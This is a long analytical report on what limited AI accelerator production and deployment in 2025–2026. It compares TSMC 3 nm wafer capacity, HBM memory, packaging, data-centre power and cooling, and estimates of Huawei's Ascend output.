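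Demand then grew faster than the controls had reduced it. Nvidia's spending on HBM rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, partly because the B300 has 288 GB of memory, while the whole market only doubled. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their HBM for the year. Epoch AI also cites reports that large customers offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines to equip them, which suggests that they could not simply order more.

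A large stock of a part can mean that the part is plentiful, as with the unmatched logic dies of 2023, or that it is scarce and buyers fear running out, as with the HBM Nvidia held in January 2026. Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials at the end of that month, and Epoch AI assumes that HBM made up about half of the portion for AI chips. Nvidia had said it was ordering ahead to secure components with long lead times. On the model's central assumptions, memory bought for this stock in the fourth quarter of 2025 was worth about $1 billion, or 9% of the HBM market. Without those purchases, the four designers' share of the market would have been about 88% instead of 97%.

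The redesign test fails for the same year. Memory was scarce, but designers used more of it per chip, because running large AI models takes so much memory that a chip with less would have been worth less to customers. Huawei, which could not buy HBM freely, did economise on memory. A forecaster who looked only for memory-saving designs at American companies would have concluded that memory was not a problem.

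### Why a 12% share did not mean idle logic

Phones, PCs and network chips filled most of the advanced logic lines in 2025, so the 88% of capacity that AI chips did not use was not spare. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four AI designers combined. Epoch AI calls logic a "softer constraint" because AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding other customers. To double accelerator output, they would have needed another 12% of the world's advanced wafers, but TSMC would also have had to build almost as much new packaging capacity as it already had.

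AI's share of logic was also small in 2023, when many lines were idle. The share alone doesn't show whether fabs have spare capacity, so a forecaster also needs to know how full they are.

AI chip designers also become less able to outbid other buyers as AI grows, and this ability fell abruptly in 2026. The 12% covers 3 nm and 5 nm wafers together. Most accelerators in 2025 still used the 5 nm family, but then nearly all the main designers moved to 3 nm at about the same time.

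### 2026: the shortage of 3 nm wafers

Chiam, Xie and Wang wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, March 2026) that wafer production capacity had replaced packaging as the dominant bottleneck, and that TSMC's 3 nm process was perhaps the largest constraint. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use this process, as do many of the processors and network chips used alongside them.

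Together these AI products take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, by their estimate. By the 1/s rule, AI could get at most 67% more 3 nm wafers in 2026 by taking everything from phones and PCs, and only 16% more in 2027. These shares count processors and network chips as well as accelerators, so they are not directly comparable with the 12% for 2025, but AI's share is clearly rising.

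TSMC was slow to prepare for the demand for AI chips. Its capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as that demand took off, according to Stratechery's January 2026 essay *TSMC Risk*. Spending rose 37% in 2025, to $41 billion. In January Wei said that the 2026 budget, then $52 to 56 billion, would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little in 2027, so in the short term TSMC has to get more from its existing fabs. It has converted 5 nm tools and moved some production steps to other fabs, and Chiam and colleagues expected its 3 nm lines to run above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of the year. TSMC explained in April that it used to stop adding capacity to a process once output reached the planned level, but it is now building new fabs for its 3 nm process, which entered production in 2022.

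### 2026: the shortage of memory

Others consider memory the main constraint. In May, Epoch AI wrote that the memory bottleneck would probably continue through 2027, with logic becoming a more serious problem over the next few years. Chuang (2026) also identifies memory as the main constraint in *Compute is no longer the AI bottleneck. Memory is*, a July column in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES.

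Chiam and colleagues call memory the next biggest constraint and expect little relief soon. By the time they wrote, the shortage had spread from HBM to DRAM in general, because the two compete for the same wafers. A gigabit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio approaches four with HBM4. By their figures, HBM makes up about 9% of demand for DRAM bits in 2026, which works out to roughly a quarter of the wafers.

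Rubin's servers add to memory demand because they use three times as much ordinary memory per processor as the previous generation. Nvidia is also asking for HBM4 that sends about 11 gigabits a second through each connection, a speed that memory makers struggle to reach at acceptable yields. A lower speed target would therefore raise the supply of usable stacks without any new factory.

The two shortages are also connected, because a lack of 3 nm wafers can limit the output of HBM as well as accelerators. Each HBM stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that controls the memory above it, and TSMC lists HBM base dies among the products that use its 3 nm process.

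### Why prices do not settle the question

If prices equalled shadow prices, comparing margins would show which input was scarcer, and the answer would clearly be memory. TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, while Wei told analysts that a memory company's was 86%.

But TSMC does not charge what the market would bear. On the July call Wei said he would like to raise prices four or five times over, but that customers could not survive it and TSMC wanted to keep their trust. Instead, TSMC decides how many wafers each customer gets. A wafer may be worth far more to Nvidia than Nvidia pays for it, and the difference adds to Nvidia's profits instead of TSMC's. A forecaster who compared only the suppliers' margins would therefore underestimate the shortage of logic wafers.

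The 86% does not measure HBM either. According to Chiam and colleagues, margins on ordinary DRAM had approached or passed those on HBM, because HBM buyers had agreed prices in earlier contracts. In 2026, memory makers therefore no longer had a clear reason to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Customers who want more HBM will probably have to pay more for it in the 2027 contracts. Until they do, HBM can stay in short supply even where memory makers have wafers that could produce it.

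### Could wafers from phones make up the difference?

A better way to compare logic and memory is to estimate how much extra wafers would increase output. Chiam and colleagues estimate how many more accelerators TSMC could produce in 2026 if it used some of the 437,000 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones to make AI chips instead. They consider this plausible because expensive memory was raising phone prices and reducing sales.

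| Share of smartphone wafers moved | Extra Rubin accelerators | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

The larger shift would yield about six Rubins per wafer, close to the seven that Patel's figures for a gigawatt imply. It would add about 12% to the 5.9 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in the year. These numbers are upper limits based on logic alone, because the extra chips would still need memory and packaging.

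Each Rubin carries 288 GB of HBM4, so 0.7 million of them would need 1.6 billion gigabits. Producing that much HBM4 takes about as many wafers as producing 6 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM. The servers would need another 4.3 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM, bringing the total to the equivalent of a little over 10 billion.

A 10% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about that much memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that it would release 11 billion gigabits, or about 3% of total DRAM demand. However, they think memory makers had already planned for a fall of 10 to 15%, so other buyers have probably taken that memory. Supplying the extra Rubins would require a larger fall in consumer shipments, or taking memory from other servers.

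A deeper slump, with consumer shipments down 25%, would free enough wafers to raise HBM supply by 20 to 27%, if memory makers had the equipment to stack it. Those wafers would otherwise produce about 28 billion gigabits of memory, equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand in bits, but they would produce only a third to a quarter as many bits of HBM.

On this evidence, 3 nm wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit output at nearly the same level in 2026. If only wafer supply grew, the HBM shortage would soon limit output. More HBM alone would help only if designers had dies waiting for it, and nobody has reported a large stock of 3 nm dies like the one Nvidia built up in 2023. A 2026 forecast that considers only one of these inputs and assumes there will be enough of the other is likely to be too high.

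### Packaging: easing, or still a limit?

In March, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing. Four months later, Wei said TSMC's packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth.

TSMC's planning can explain much of the contradiction. The company has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it cannot make, so it sizes packaging to the 3 nm output it expects. This brings the packaging ceiling in the minimum formula down to the logic ceiling, and both kinds of line run nearly full. High use of packaging lines therefore no longer shows, as it did in early 2025, that packaging is the underlying problem, because it may only reflect this planning.

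The same planning means that if fabs produce more wafers than TSMC expected, packaging runs short until new lines open. TSMC spent the first half of 2026 looking for every extra 3 nm wafer, which may be why Wei's description in July was more pessimistic than the one in March. He also had a commercial reason to stress the shortage, since analysts had asked whether Intel's rival packaging threatened TSMC's business.

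Customers' behaviour suggests that the packaging shortage is real for at least some of them. Google and Amazon have begun to use Intel's EMIB packaging to different degrees, and Nvidia turned to Amkor, an independent packaging company, to package H200s meant for China. Packaging is a less lasting limit than 3 nm wafers because these alternatives exist and packaging lines take less time to build.

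### Late 2026

TSMC's third-quarter results show how quickly supply can grow during a shortage. According to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), which includes a Chinese transcript of the October call, 3 nm chips rose from 25% of wafer revenue in the first quarter to 33% in the third, while total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion. If wafer revenue grew in line with the total, 3 nm revenue rose by about 70% in six months while 5 nm revenue stayed flat. Higher prices may explain part of the increase, but the pattern is consistent with TSMC converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm.

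Demand grew as well. TSMC announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, and moved the start of 3 nm production in Arizona up to the third quarter of 2027. Even so, it expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박's *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (2026), a Korean report on the call. Chipmaking tools had also become hard to get, although in July TSMC had foreseen no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. After sending teams to inspect American data centres and their power supply, the company still judged that demand for chips exceeded what it could make.

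Morehead cites a Reuters report from July in which SK Hynix's chief executive predicted a worse shortage in 2027 and demand above supply beyond 2030. The three big memory makers had already sold their output for a year ahead. Suppliers have an interest in saying that their product will stay scarce, but buyers outside AI have felt the shortage too. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) connects demand for HBM to memory shortages across several industries and also raises the risk of overcapacity later. In November, *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) described American companies considering buying ordinary DRAM from China because supplies were so tight.

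Smaller inputs have also become scarce. The substrate, the board beneath the silicon wiring layer, connects the package to the rest of the server. Its makers need insulating film, fine glass cloth to keep the board stiff, and specialised equipment. In *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment*, Wu (2026) reported in September that the main constraint on substrate production was shifting from such materials to the equipment. A forecaster who tracks only logic, HBM and CoWoS could therefore miss the binding input.

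TSMC has run into the same problem with its own equipment and with chips made on older processes. In July Wei said testing machines were short because some customers' products needed more testing, so TSMC had to move some of its capital budget to buying the machines. Power-management chips were also short, although foundries make them on decades-old processes such as 90 nm. Demand for most other chips from those older lines was weak.

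## When do power and cooling limit compute instead of chips?

Unlike a shortage of wafers, memory or testing machines, a shortage of electricity or cooling does not stop factories from making accelerators. Accelerators that data centers cannot power or cool go into storage or to another country.

Suppose a country receives 1 million accelerators in a year but adds power for only 800,000, so it stores the other 200,000. If it receives 900,000 more the next year and adds power for 1.2 million, it can run all 1.1 million waiting accelerators, and chips are the limit again. The power shortage delayed a fifth of the first year's compute, and the stored chips lost value as newer models came out. If the shortage lasts for years, it also reduces production, because buyers who already have chips in storage eventually order fewer.

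Counts of AI chips usually don't separate delivered chips from running ones. For example, Epoch AI tracks accelerators that are delivered and ready to install in its *AI Chip Sales* database, but warns that bringing them online can take longer.

### From gigawatts to accelerators

A data centre uses some of its electricity for cooling and loses some in converting the voltage. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.25, the site draws 1.25 watts for every watt that the equipment uses. The conversion is then

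accelerators running = facility power ÷ PUE ÷ power per accelerator

where the power per accelerator includes its share of the server's other processors, memory and network equipment. A 1 GW facility with a PUE of 1.25 and 2 kW per accelerator can run 1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.25 ÷ 2 kW = 400,000 accelerators. That matches NVIDIA's own figure for Rubin. The 2 kW is also close to what current racks draw. Patel puts a rack at 120 to 140 kW, which for 72 accelerators is 1.7 to 1.9 kW each, before any network equipment outside the rack.

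Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW. It approximates facility power by multiplying each chip's rated power by 2.5, which covers servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. At that ratio, the 2.5 kW of facility power per accelerator in the example above corresponds to a chip rated at 1 kW. Elsewhere Epoch gives the multiplier as roughly two, in which case a gigawatt would power 500,000 such chips instead of 400,000.

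Differences in PUE matter less. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates an average PUE of 1.145 for American AI facilities in 2024 and 1.45 for all American data centres. A gigawatt would run about 437,000 accelerators at a PUE of 1.145 and 345,000 at 1.45. These are annual averages, but cooling uses the most power on the hottest days, and a site with a fixed power connection has to plan for those days. A PUE of 1.25 is therefore reasonable for estimating capacity, even at an efficient site.

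A forecaster can make a bigger mistake by mixing up different kinds of gigawatt.

| One gigawatt of | Accelerators it supports, at 2 kW each |
|---|---|
| Power for computing equipment | 500,000 |
| Power for the whole facility | 400,000 |
| Generating capacity | 300,000 |

The last row uses Patel's figures for PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States. PJM wants about 20% more capacity than it needs and assumes that turbines run at 90% of their rating. Requests for grid connections are even harder to convert. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half their connection capacity on average, because operators request extra for backup systems and maintenance.

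### Why dense racks need liquid cooling

Nearly all the electricity that a rack uses turns into heat. To remove 130 kW with air that warms by 15°C, fans would have to push about 7 cubic metres of air through the rack every second. The front of a rack is little more than a square metre, so the air would move at around 20 km/h. Water absorbs far more heat per unit of volume, so about 2 litres a second would remove the same amount. Operators therefore pump liquid through metal plates on top of the chips, and a heat exchanger passes the heat to a second loop that releases it outside.

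Engineers pack accelerators this tightly because short connections let the chips exchange data quickly. Patel expects racks in Nvidia's next design, Kyber, to draw almost a megawatt and therefore need seven times as much cooling.

Cooling can limit compute even where power is available. An older data centre may have spare electricity but not the cooling to run Nvidia's newest racks. *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) reports that SambaNova is selling air-cooled racks for answering AI queries to telecoms companies and shared data centres, because new AI sites take too long to build. SambaNova has an obvious interest in that explanation, but its racks do show that some power is usable only with chips that suit the site's cooling.

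Liquid cooling also saves electricity. Smith and colleagues find that data centres with liquid cooling have the lowest PUEs. They attribute most of the fall in the American average, from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024, to servers moving into these data centres.

### Which parts take longest to get

Lovely puts the average wait for power at about four years, and equipment can still delay a project after that. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie survey that puts the average delivery time for large power transformers at 128 weeks. These transformers reduce the very high voltage of long-distance lines to a level that a building can use. The largest ones, which connect power plants to the grid, take 144 weeks. With the average 128-week wait, a developer who orders a transformer in December 2026 would receive it in the spring of 2029.

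Gas turbines also have to be ordered early. Chevron bought seven large ones from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. Patel says part of Google's 2026 capital spending is deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Cooling units also have to arrive on time, and installing them requires plumbers, whom Patel counts among the main constraints.

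Given these delivery times, most of the transformers and large turbines that will serve data centres in 2028 are already on order, so manufacturers' order books are a better guide to that year than companies' announcements. The exceptions are smaller generators, which developers can buy much later, and sites that already have power.

### Chips that Microsoft could not plug in

The best-known evidence of a power shortage comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In an interview reported in November 2025, when the host asked whether the industry might end up with too many chips, Nadella answered that Microsoft's problem was power, and building fast enough close to it. He said the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in, and added, "I don't have warm shells to plug into" (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*). A warm shell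 is a data centre building with power and water already connected, ready for servers.

Two months later, TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts the opposite. He had asked the cloud companies that buy TSMC's customers' chips whether they would have enough electricity. They replied that they had started working on it five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". TSMC also looked into the supply of turbines, nuclear plants, racks and cooling systems, and Wei said "so far, so good", according to Stratechery.

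Incentives may have shaped both statements. Nadella was arguing against the idea of a chip glut. The cloud companies wanted TSMC to build more fabs, so they had little reason to tell it that they had nowhere to put the chips. The two statements are also compatible. Nadella described one company's buildings in late 2025 and didn't say how many chips were idle, while Wei described what limited supply to the whole industry.

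The shortages of HBM and packaging in 2025 fit Wei's account better, because a general lack of power would have led chip designers to cut their orders. Nadella's remark shows at most that power was limiting installed compute at some of Microsoft's sites. The case for power as the main limit is even weaker for 2024, because packaging lines were full that winter.

### Is American power a solvable problem?

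Patel expects electricity to stop being a major bottleneck within a couple of years, because the United States can generate it in many ways, most of them with much simpler supply chains than chips. Besides big combined-cycle turbines, developers can buy converted aircraft engines, truck and ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Patel expects each of these to supply tens of gigawatts, and about half of new data centre capacity at the end of the decade to have its own generators. These generators cost more than a grid connection but let developers avoid the queue for one.

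Companies can afford more expensive power plants because electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks developers could pay $3,500. For an accelerator that needs 2.5 kW of facility power, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $5,000, or 11 cents an hour over five years. In October 2026, renting a B200 accelerator cost about $6 an hour.

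Patel also sees spare capacity in the existing grid. Utilities build enough plants for the hottest day of summer, and much of that capacity sits idle for the rest of the year. If batteries or backup plants covered the peak, data centres could use perhaps 20% of the roughly one-terawatt grid, or 200 GW. Patel concedes the regulation would be difficult.

Labour is the weak point in this case. By the interviewer's count, about 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 workers. Patel accepts that labour is a huge constraint and expects developers to ease it by importing large factory-built sections, such as whole rows of servers with power and cooling already attached.

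High prices don't remove every obstacle to on-site generation. A developer with its own gas plant still needs a pipeline, and 卜 reports in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg column from October 2026, that Oracle's project in New Mexico ran into trouble over a pipeline permit. Patel's argument is good evidence that American power supply will respond to high prices over several years, but much weaker evidence about 2026 and 2027, when permits, electricians and transformers on order largely determine which data centers can open.

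### Stored chips and late data centres in 2026

By autumn 2026, internal Amazon emails had added to the evidence of idle chips from Nadella's remark. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) summarises the emails, which Business Insider obtained. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion a month after that. It was storing some racks in warehouses because their intended sites lacked power, and one team complained that it had no clear forecast of when they would be installed. *媒体爆料* (龙, 2026) gives more of the documents' wording, according to which the data centres had room for more racks but too little electricity to turn them on.

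At an assumed price of $4 million a rack, $3 billion buys about 750 racks, or 54,000 accelerators. That is about 11% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in an average month of 2026. The number in storage depends on how long each rack waits, which is not in the emails. If every rack waited three months, Amazon would have around 160,000 accelerators in storage, less than 3% of Nvidia's output for the year. Amazon calls it "best business practice" to keep finished racks near a site until the power is ready, and some waiting is normal in any large project.

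The stored racks are also evidence that chips are scarce. Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre. It now pays earlier because, according to 龙, competition for Nvidia's chips is so fierce that a buyer who waits until the data centre is ready may lose them. Nvidia's stockpile of HBM in January 2026 was ambiguous in the same way.

A shortage of either chips or power would raise accelerator rental prices, so those prices can't show which one is the bottleneck. The B200 rental price rose about 40% between its January low and October, which shows that accelerators already running are scarce. It would be more informative to compare the price of an uninstalled accelerator with the rent for an empty building with power. If power is the bottleneck, the rent should rise relative to the accelerator price.

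Nvidia's behaviour hints at this. The company has guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's rent obligations to help a developer, SB Energy, build data centres. It is supporting buildings much as chip buyers offered to pay for memory production lines in 2025, probably because it worries that customers will have nowhere to put its chips. Its latest results list shortages of land, power, buildings and capital as risks to its business.

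Figures for delayed construction look dramatic but need careful reading:

- In July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported that as much as half of the capacity due that year could be late.
- In September, Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, cited a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50 to 60% of planned capacity would come online, and blamed shortages of skilled labour and equipment as well as local opposition.
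- 卜 reports that builders had not started work on half of the large projects announced during 2026.

Only the first of these directly concerns the supply of compute in 2026. Developers often plan more sites than they intend to build, so a low completion rate can mean that the plans were inflated. A large project announced in the summer would rarely be under construction by October anyway.

Delays on the scale Patrizio describes could still change which input limits compute in the United States. In March, Patel expected about 20 GW of computing equipment to start running there during 2026, enough for 10 million accelerators at 2 kW each. If half of that were delayed, there would be enough power for only 5 million. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million for the whole world, and Google and Amazon will add their own chips to that total. Many of these accelerators go abroad, so American power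 might still be sufficient, but the margin would be thin.

Morgan Stanley expects the problem to get worse. According to 卜, it forecasts that the American power shortfall in 2028 will equal about a third of the electricity needed to run the chips it expects to be sold. That estimate depends on chip sales as well as power supply. If the 3 nm and memory shortages kept chip sales a third below the forecast, the shortfall would disappear.

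Companies can also get more compute from the power they have. BloombergNEF, a research firm, suggests replacing old chips in existing data centres with Nvidia's latest. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 to 1.75 kW of facility power, so a gigawatt runs about 570,000 to 700,000 of them. The average Nvidia accelerator made in 2026 has 3.9 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so at 2.5 kW each, a gigawatt runs enough of them to provide about 1.6 million H100e, two to three times as much compute as the H100s. The building would need liquid cooling, and the owner would be retiring chips that still earn good rental income. Companies could also install the new accelerators in countries with more electricity to spare, which would reduce American installed compute without changing the world total.

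### Checking electricity forecasts against chip supply

An electric utility that forecasts demand from data centres is also forecasting compute, usually implicitly. It starts with customers' requests for power and assumes that chips will be available to use it. Because this forecast relies on a single input, it can be too high even when the utility has counted the requests correctly.

Requests for grid power are inflated, because a developer choosing between several locations can apply in all of them at little cost. S&P Global (2025) reports that AEP, an American utility, had requests for 190 GW of new demand, about five times the size of its system. Customers had made financial commitments for only 24 GW by 2030, including 18 GW for data centres. Utilities allow for inflated requests in their forecasts, but perhaps not enough. Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using 'unrealistically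 high load factors'* summarises a study by the consultancy Grid Strategies, in which utilities expected 90 GW of new data centre demand by 2030 and independent analysts expected about 65 GW. The difference of about 25 GW would power about 10 million accelerators at 2.5 kW each.

London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) tested the utilities' forecasts against the supply of chips. The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned the study, partly out of concern that households would pay for power plants that data centres never used. The calculation had four steps:

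1. Add up the forecasts of utilities and grid operators covering 77% of American generating capacity. They implied 57 GW of growth from 2025 to 2030.
2. Estimate the power each new AI chip requires, with its share of cooling and other equipment. The result was about 1.5 kW in 2025, rising to 1.75 kW in 2030.
3. Divide the growth by the power per chip. The United States would need about 5.8 million new chips a year.
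4. Estimate world production. The study took the 3.85 million data centre GPUs shipped in 2023 and applied growth rates from forecasts for the chip industry, reaching 7.9 million in 2030.

World production over the six years would then support 63 GW, and the United States would need 90% of it. The country had less than half of the world's data centre capacity in 2024, so London Economics International concluded that developers could not build all the forecast capacity.

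The study was right to compare two inputs, but its estimate of chip supply was much too low. It used growth rates of mostly 7.6 to 11% a year, which describe the semiconductor industry as a whole. AI chips used so little of the world's advanced logic in 2025 that their output could grow far faster. The study's method gives about 5.6 million chips worldwide in 2026, fewer than Epoch expects from Nvidia alone. The chips also use more power than the study assumed. At 2.5 kW each, Nvidia's 2026 output would need almost 15 GW, while the study's figures for that year imply less than 9 GW for all manufacturers.

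Smith and colleagues at Berkeley put accelerator shipments in the United States at just over 7 million in 2024 and 19 million in 2030. They include custom chips such as Google's and assume that all of those are installed in the United States. If shipments grow linearly, they total 84 million from 2025 to 2030, compared with 39 million worldwide in the London Economics study. Even at that study's own power per chip, the 84 million would need about 139 GW, so the utilities' 57 GW looks possible on these figures.

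These shipment forecasts are uncertain too. Smith and colleagues found that the market research firm IDC had cut its forecast of units shipped in 2030 by as much as half between editions, while raising its revenue forecast, because the industry was moving to fewer, more powerful accelerators. Multiplying an old unit forecast by a new chip's power draw will therefore overestimate electricity demand.

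Unlike the utilities' forecasts, which leave out limits on chip supply, the Berkeley forecast derives electricity demand from planned chip shipments and leaves out limits on grid power. It projects demand of 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 192 in 2024, an increase in average demand of about 52 GW. This is close to the utilities' 57 GW, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, since utilities plan for peak demand and their figure omits almost a quarter of the country. A forecast of how many accelerators will be running needs to include limits on both chip supply and the power that developers can secure.

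### Why power is a looser limit in China

China makes far fewer accelerators than American companies obtain, so it needs much less electricity to run them. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. If each needed 2.5 kW of facility power, together they would need 3.75 GW, about 15% of what the United States would need for the 20 GW of computing equipment in Patel's forecast. China's grid is larger than the American one, and the Ascends would use less than half a percent of a terawatt. Other Chinese designers' chips and imports would add to the total, but China would still need much less power than the United States unless it imported many millions of chips.

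Tom's Hardware mentions experts who consider China far ahead in electricity supply because of its investment in hydropower and nuclear plants. That lead helps China by making inefficient chips affordable to run. The accelerators Huawei produces in 2026 average about 0.6 H100e each, compared with 3.9 for Nvidia's. If every accelerator needed 2.5 kW, Huawei's would use between six and seven times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same arithmetic speed. That would be a serious handicap in the United States, where connected power is hard to get, but Huawei's customers in China can accept it as a higher electricity bill.

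China's cheap power cannot make up for its shortage of chips. In the United States, by contrast, another gigawatt at one of Amazon's unfinished sites could put stored racks to work immediately. Individual Chinese data centres may still have to wait for a grid connection or a cooling system, but a forecast of China's total installed compute should start with how many accelerators the country can make or import, and then check power.

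## Why did forecasts of Huawei's output miss?

Forecasts of Chinese accelerator production have missed by large factors even one year ahead. In June 2025 the US government put Huawei's capacity for that year at no more than 200,000 Ascends, while later estimates of its output are about 800,000. A detailed forecast for 2026 found enough Chinese-made HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends, but Epoch AI now expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million of all kinds. Huawei does not publish its output, so the later figures are also estimates.

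### The official figure for 2025

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025 that Huawei's advanced AI chip "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as quoted in the wire report *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported the figure as the most Huawei could make. Kessler called it an assessment, and the published accounts of the hearing give no method. They also don't specify whether the figure included accelerators made from stockpiled parts, or whether it referred to dies or finished devices.

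A week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given the same number for a broader category, estimating that China could make about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those for AI training or smartphones, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025). Huawei alone sells tens of millions of phones, so the number is far too low if it includes phone chips.

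Epoch AI suggests that the official figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Kessler's published remarks don't confirm this. An all-Chinese count would probably have been even lower, because 200,000 of Huawei's 910C accelerators need 1.6 million HBM stacks and China's main memory maker, CXMT, had shipped very little HBM.

Other forecasts were already much higher than the official figure. TrendForce cited a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000 Ascends in 2025. In May, TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) had reported a forecast of 700,000 by the brokerage Mizuho, which assumed that only about 30% of 910Cs would work. The official figure also implied that production had fallen by more than half, since most analysts put Huawei's 2024 output at 450,000 to 500,000.

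Kessler may have been right about some narrower quantity, but the figure was about four times too low as an estimate of how many Ascend chips Chinese customers would get in 2025.

### Dies and memory from abroad

Huawei could make far more accelerators than Chinese factories could supply because it had stockpiled foreign parts. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September report from SemiAnalysis, estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year. Of these, 653,000 were 910Cs and the rest were older 910Bs. The report describes two stockpiles:

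- TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend logic dies, which Huawei obtained in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers through a shell company.
- Chinese firms had bought 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung and mostly in the last months before the United States restricted sales at the end of 2024.

A 910C uses two dies and eight HBM stacks, and a 910B uses half as many of each. The 805,000 Ascends therefore contain about 1.5 million dies and 5.8 million stacks. If a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch assumes, Huawei needed 1.8 million dies and 7.3 million stacks. The stockpiles could cover both. A forecast that counted only new Chinese HBM would have been close to zero.

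Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. That is an upper limit, because it gives Huawei every stack and assumes that every package works. Epoch's assumptions are less generous:

| HBM from before the export controls | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Bought by Chinese firms | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs | 1.5 million |
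| Used for 610,000 910Cs | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The amounts used include stacks lost in failed packages. With the same failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million stacks would make another 280,000 910Cs.

Patel and colleagues say that Huawei had enough logic to make more accelerators in 2025 and that HBM held it back. But if Huawei ended the year with 2.8 million unused HBM stacks, either it was saving them or something else, such as packaging, limited production. There may also have been almost no unused stacks, since Huawei would have used nearly all of its supply by the end of the year if it had received 60% of the stacks instead of 80%. Nobody outside China seems to know Huawei's share well enough to settle this.

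The TSMC dies also make it hard to tell from Huawei's output how many dies its Chinese foundry, SMIC, made. Huawei's production across 2024 and 2025 needed about 2.5 million dies, including those lost in packaging, so TSMC's 2.9 million could have supplied all of it. Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC was already making Ascend dies in volume, but Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) raises the possibility that SMIC had made few or none of the dies in Huawei's 910B and 910C.

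### How firm is the figure of 800,000?

The estimates near 800,000 are not all independent. Epoch AI combined several analysts' figures. For the 910C it mostly followed SemiAnalysis, whose work was more detailed, so Epoch AI's total doesn't confirm SemiAnalysis's.

The market research firm IDC separately counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). IDC's number for Cambricon, about 116,000, is very close to the 117,436 units in that company's annual report. The match is some reason to trust IDC's counts, although IDC may have used the annual report.

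Revenue also fits 800,000 units better than 200,000. Huawei's AI processors brought in $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. With 800,000 units, the average price would be about $9,400, a little less than Nvidia charged for the H20, the weaker accelerator it designed for China. With 200,000 units, it would be $37,500, about what Nvidia charges for a far more powerful Blackwell. Some of the revenue may come from other server parts, but probably not the three quarters that would be left over if Huawei had sold 200,000 units at $9,400 each.

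Lower counts were still in circulation at the end of 2025. McGuire lists three:

- the official 200,000;
- 300,000 to 400,000, from people familiar with Huawei's plans;
- 200,000 to 300,000, credited to SemiAnalysis.

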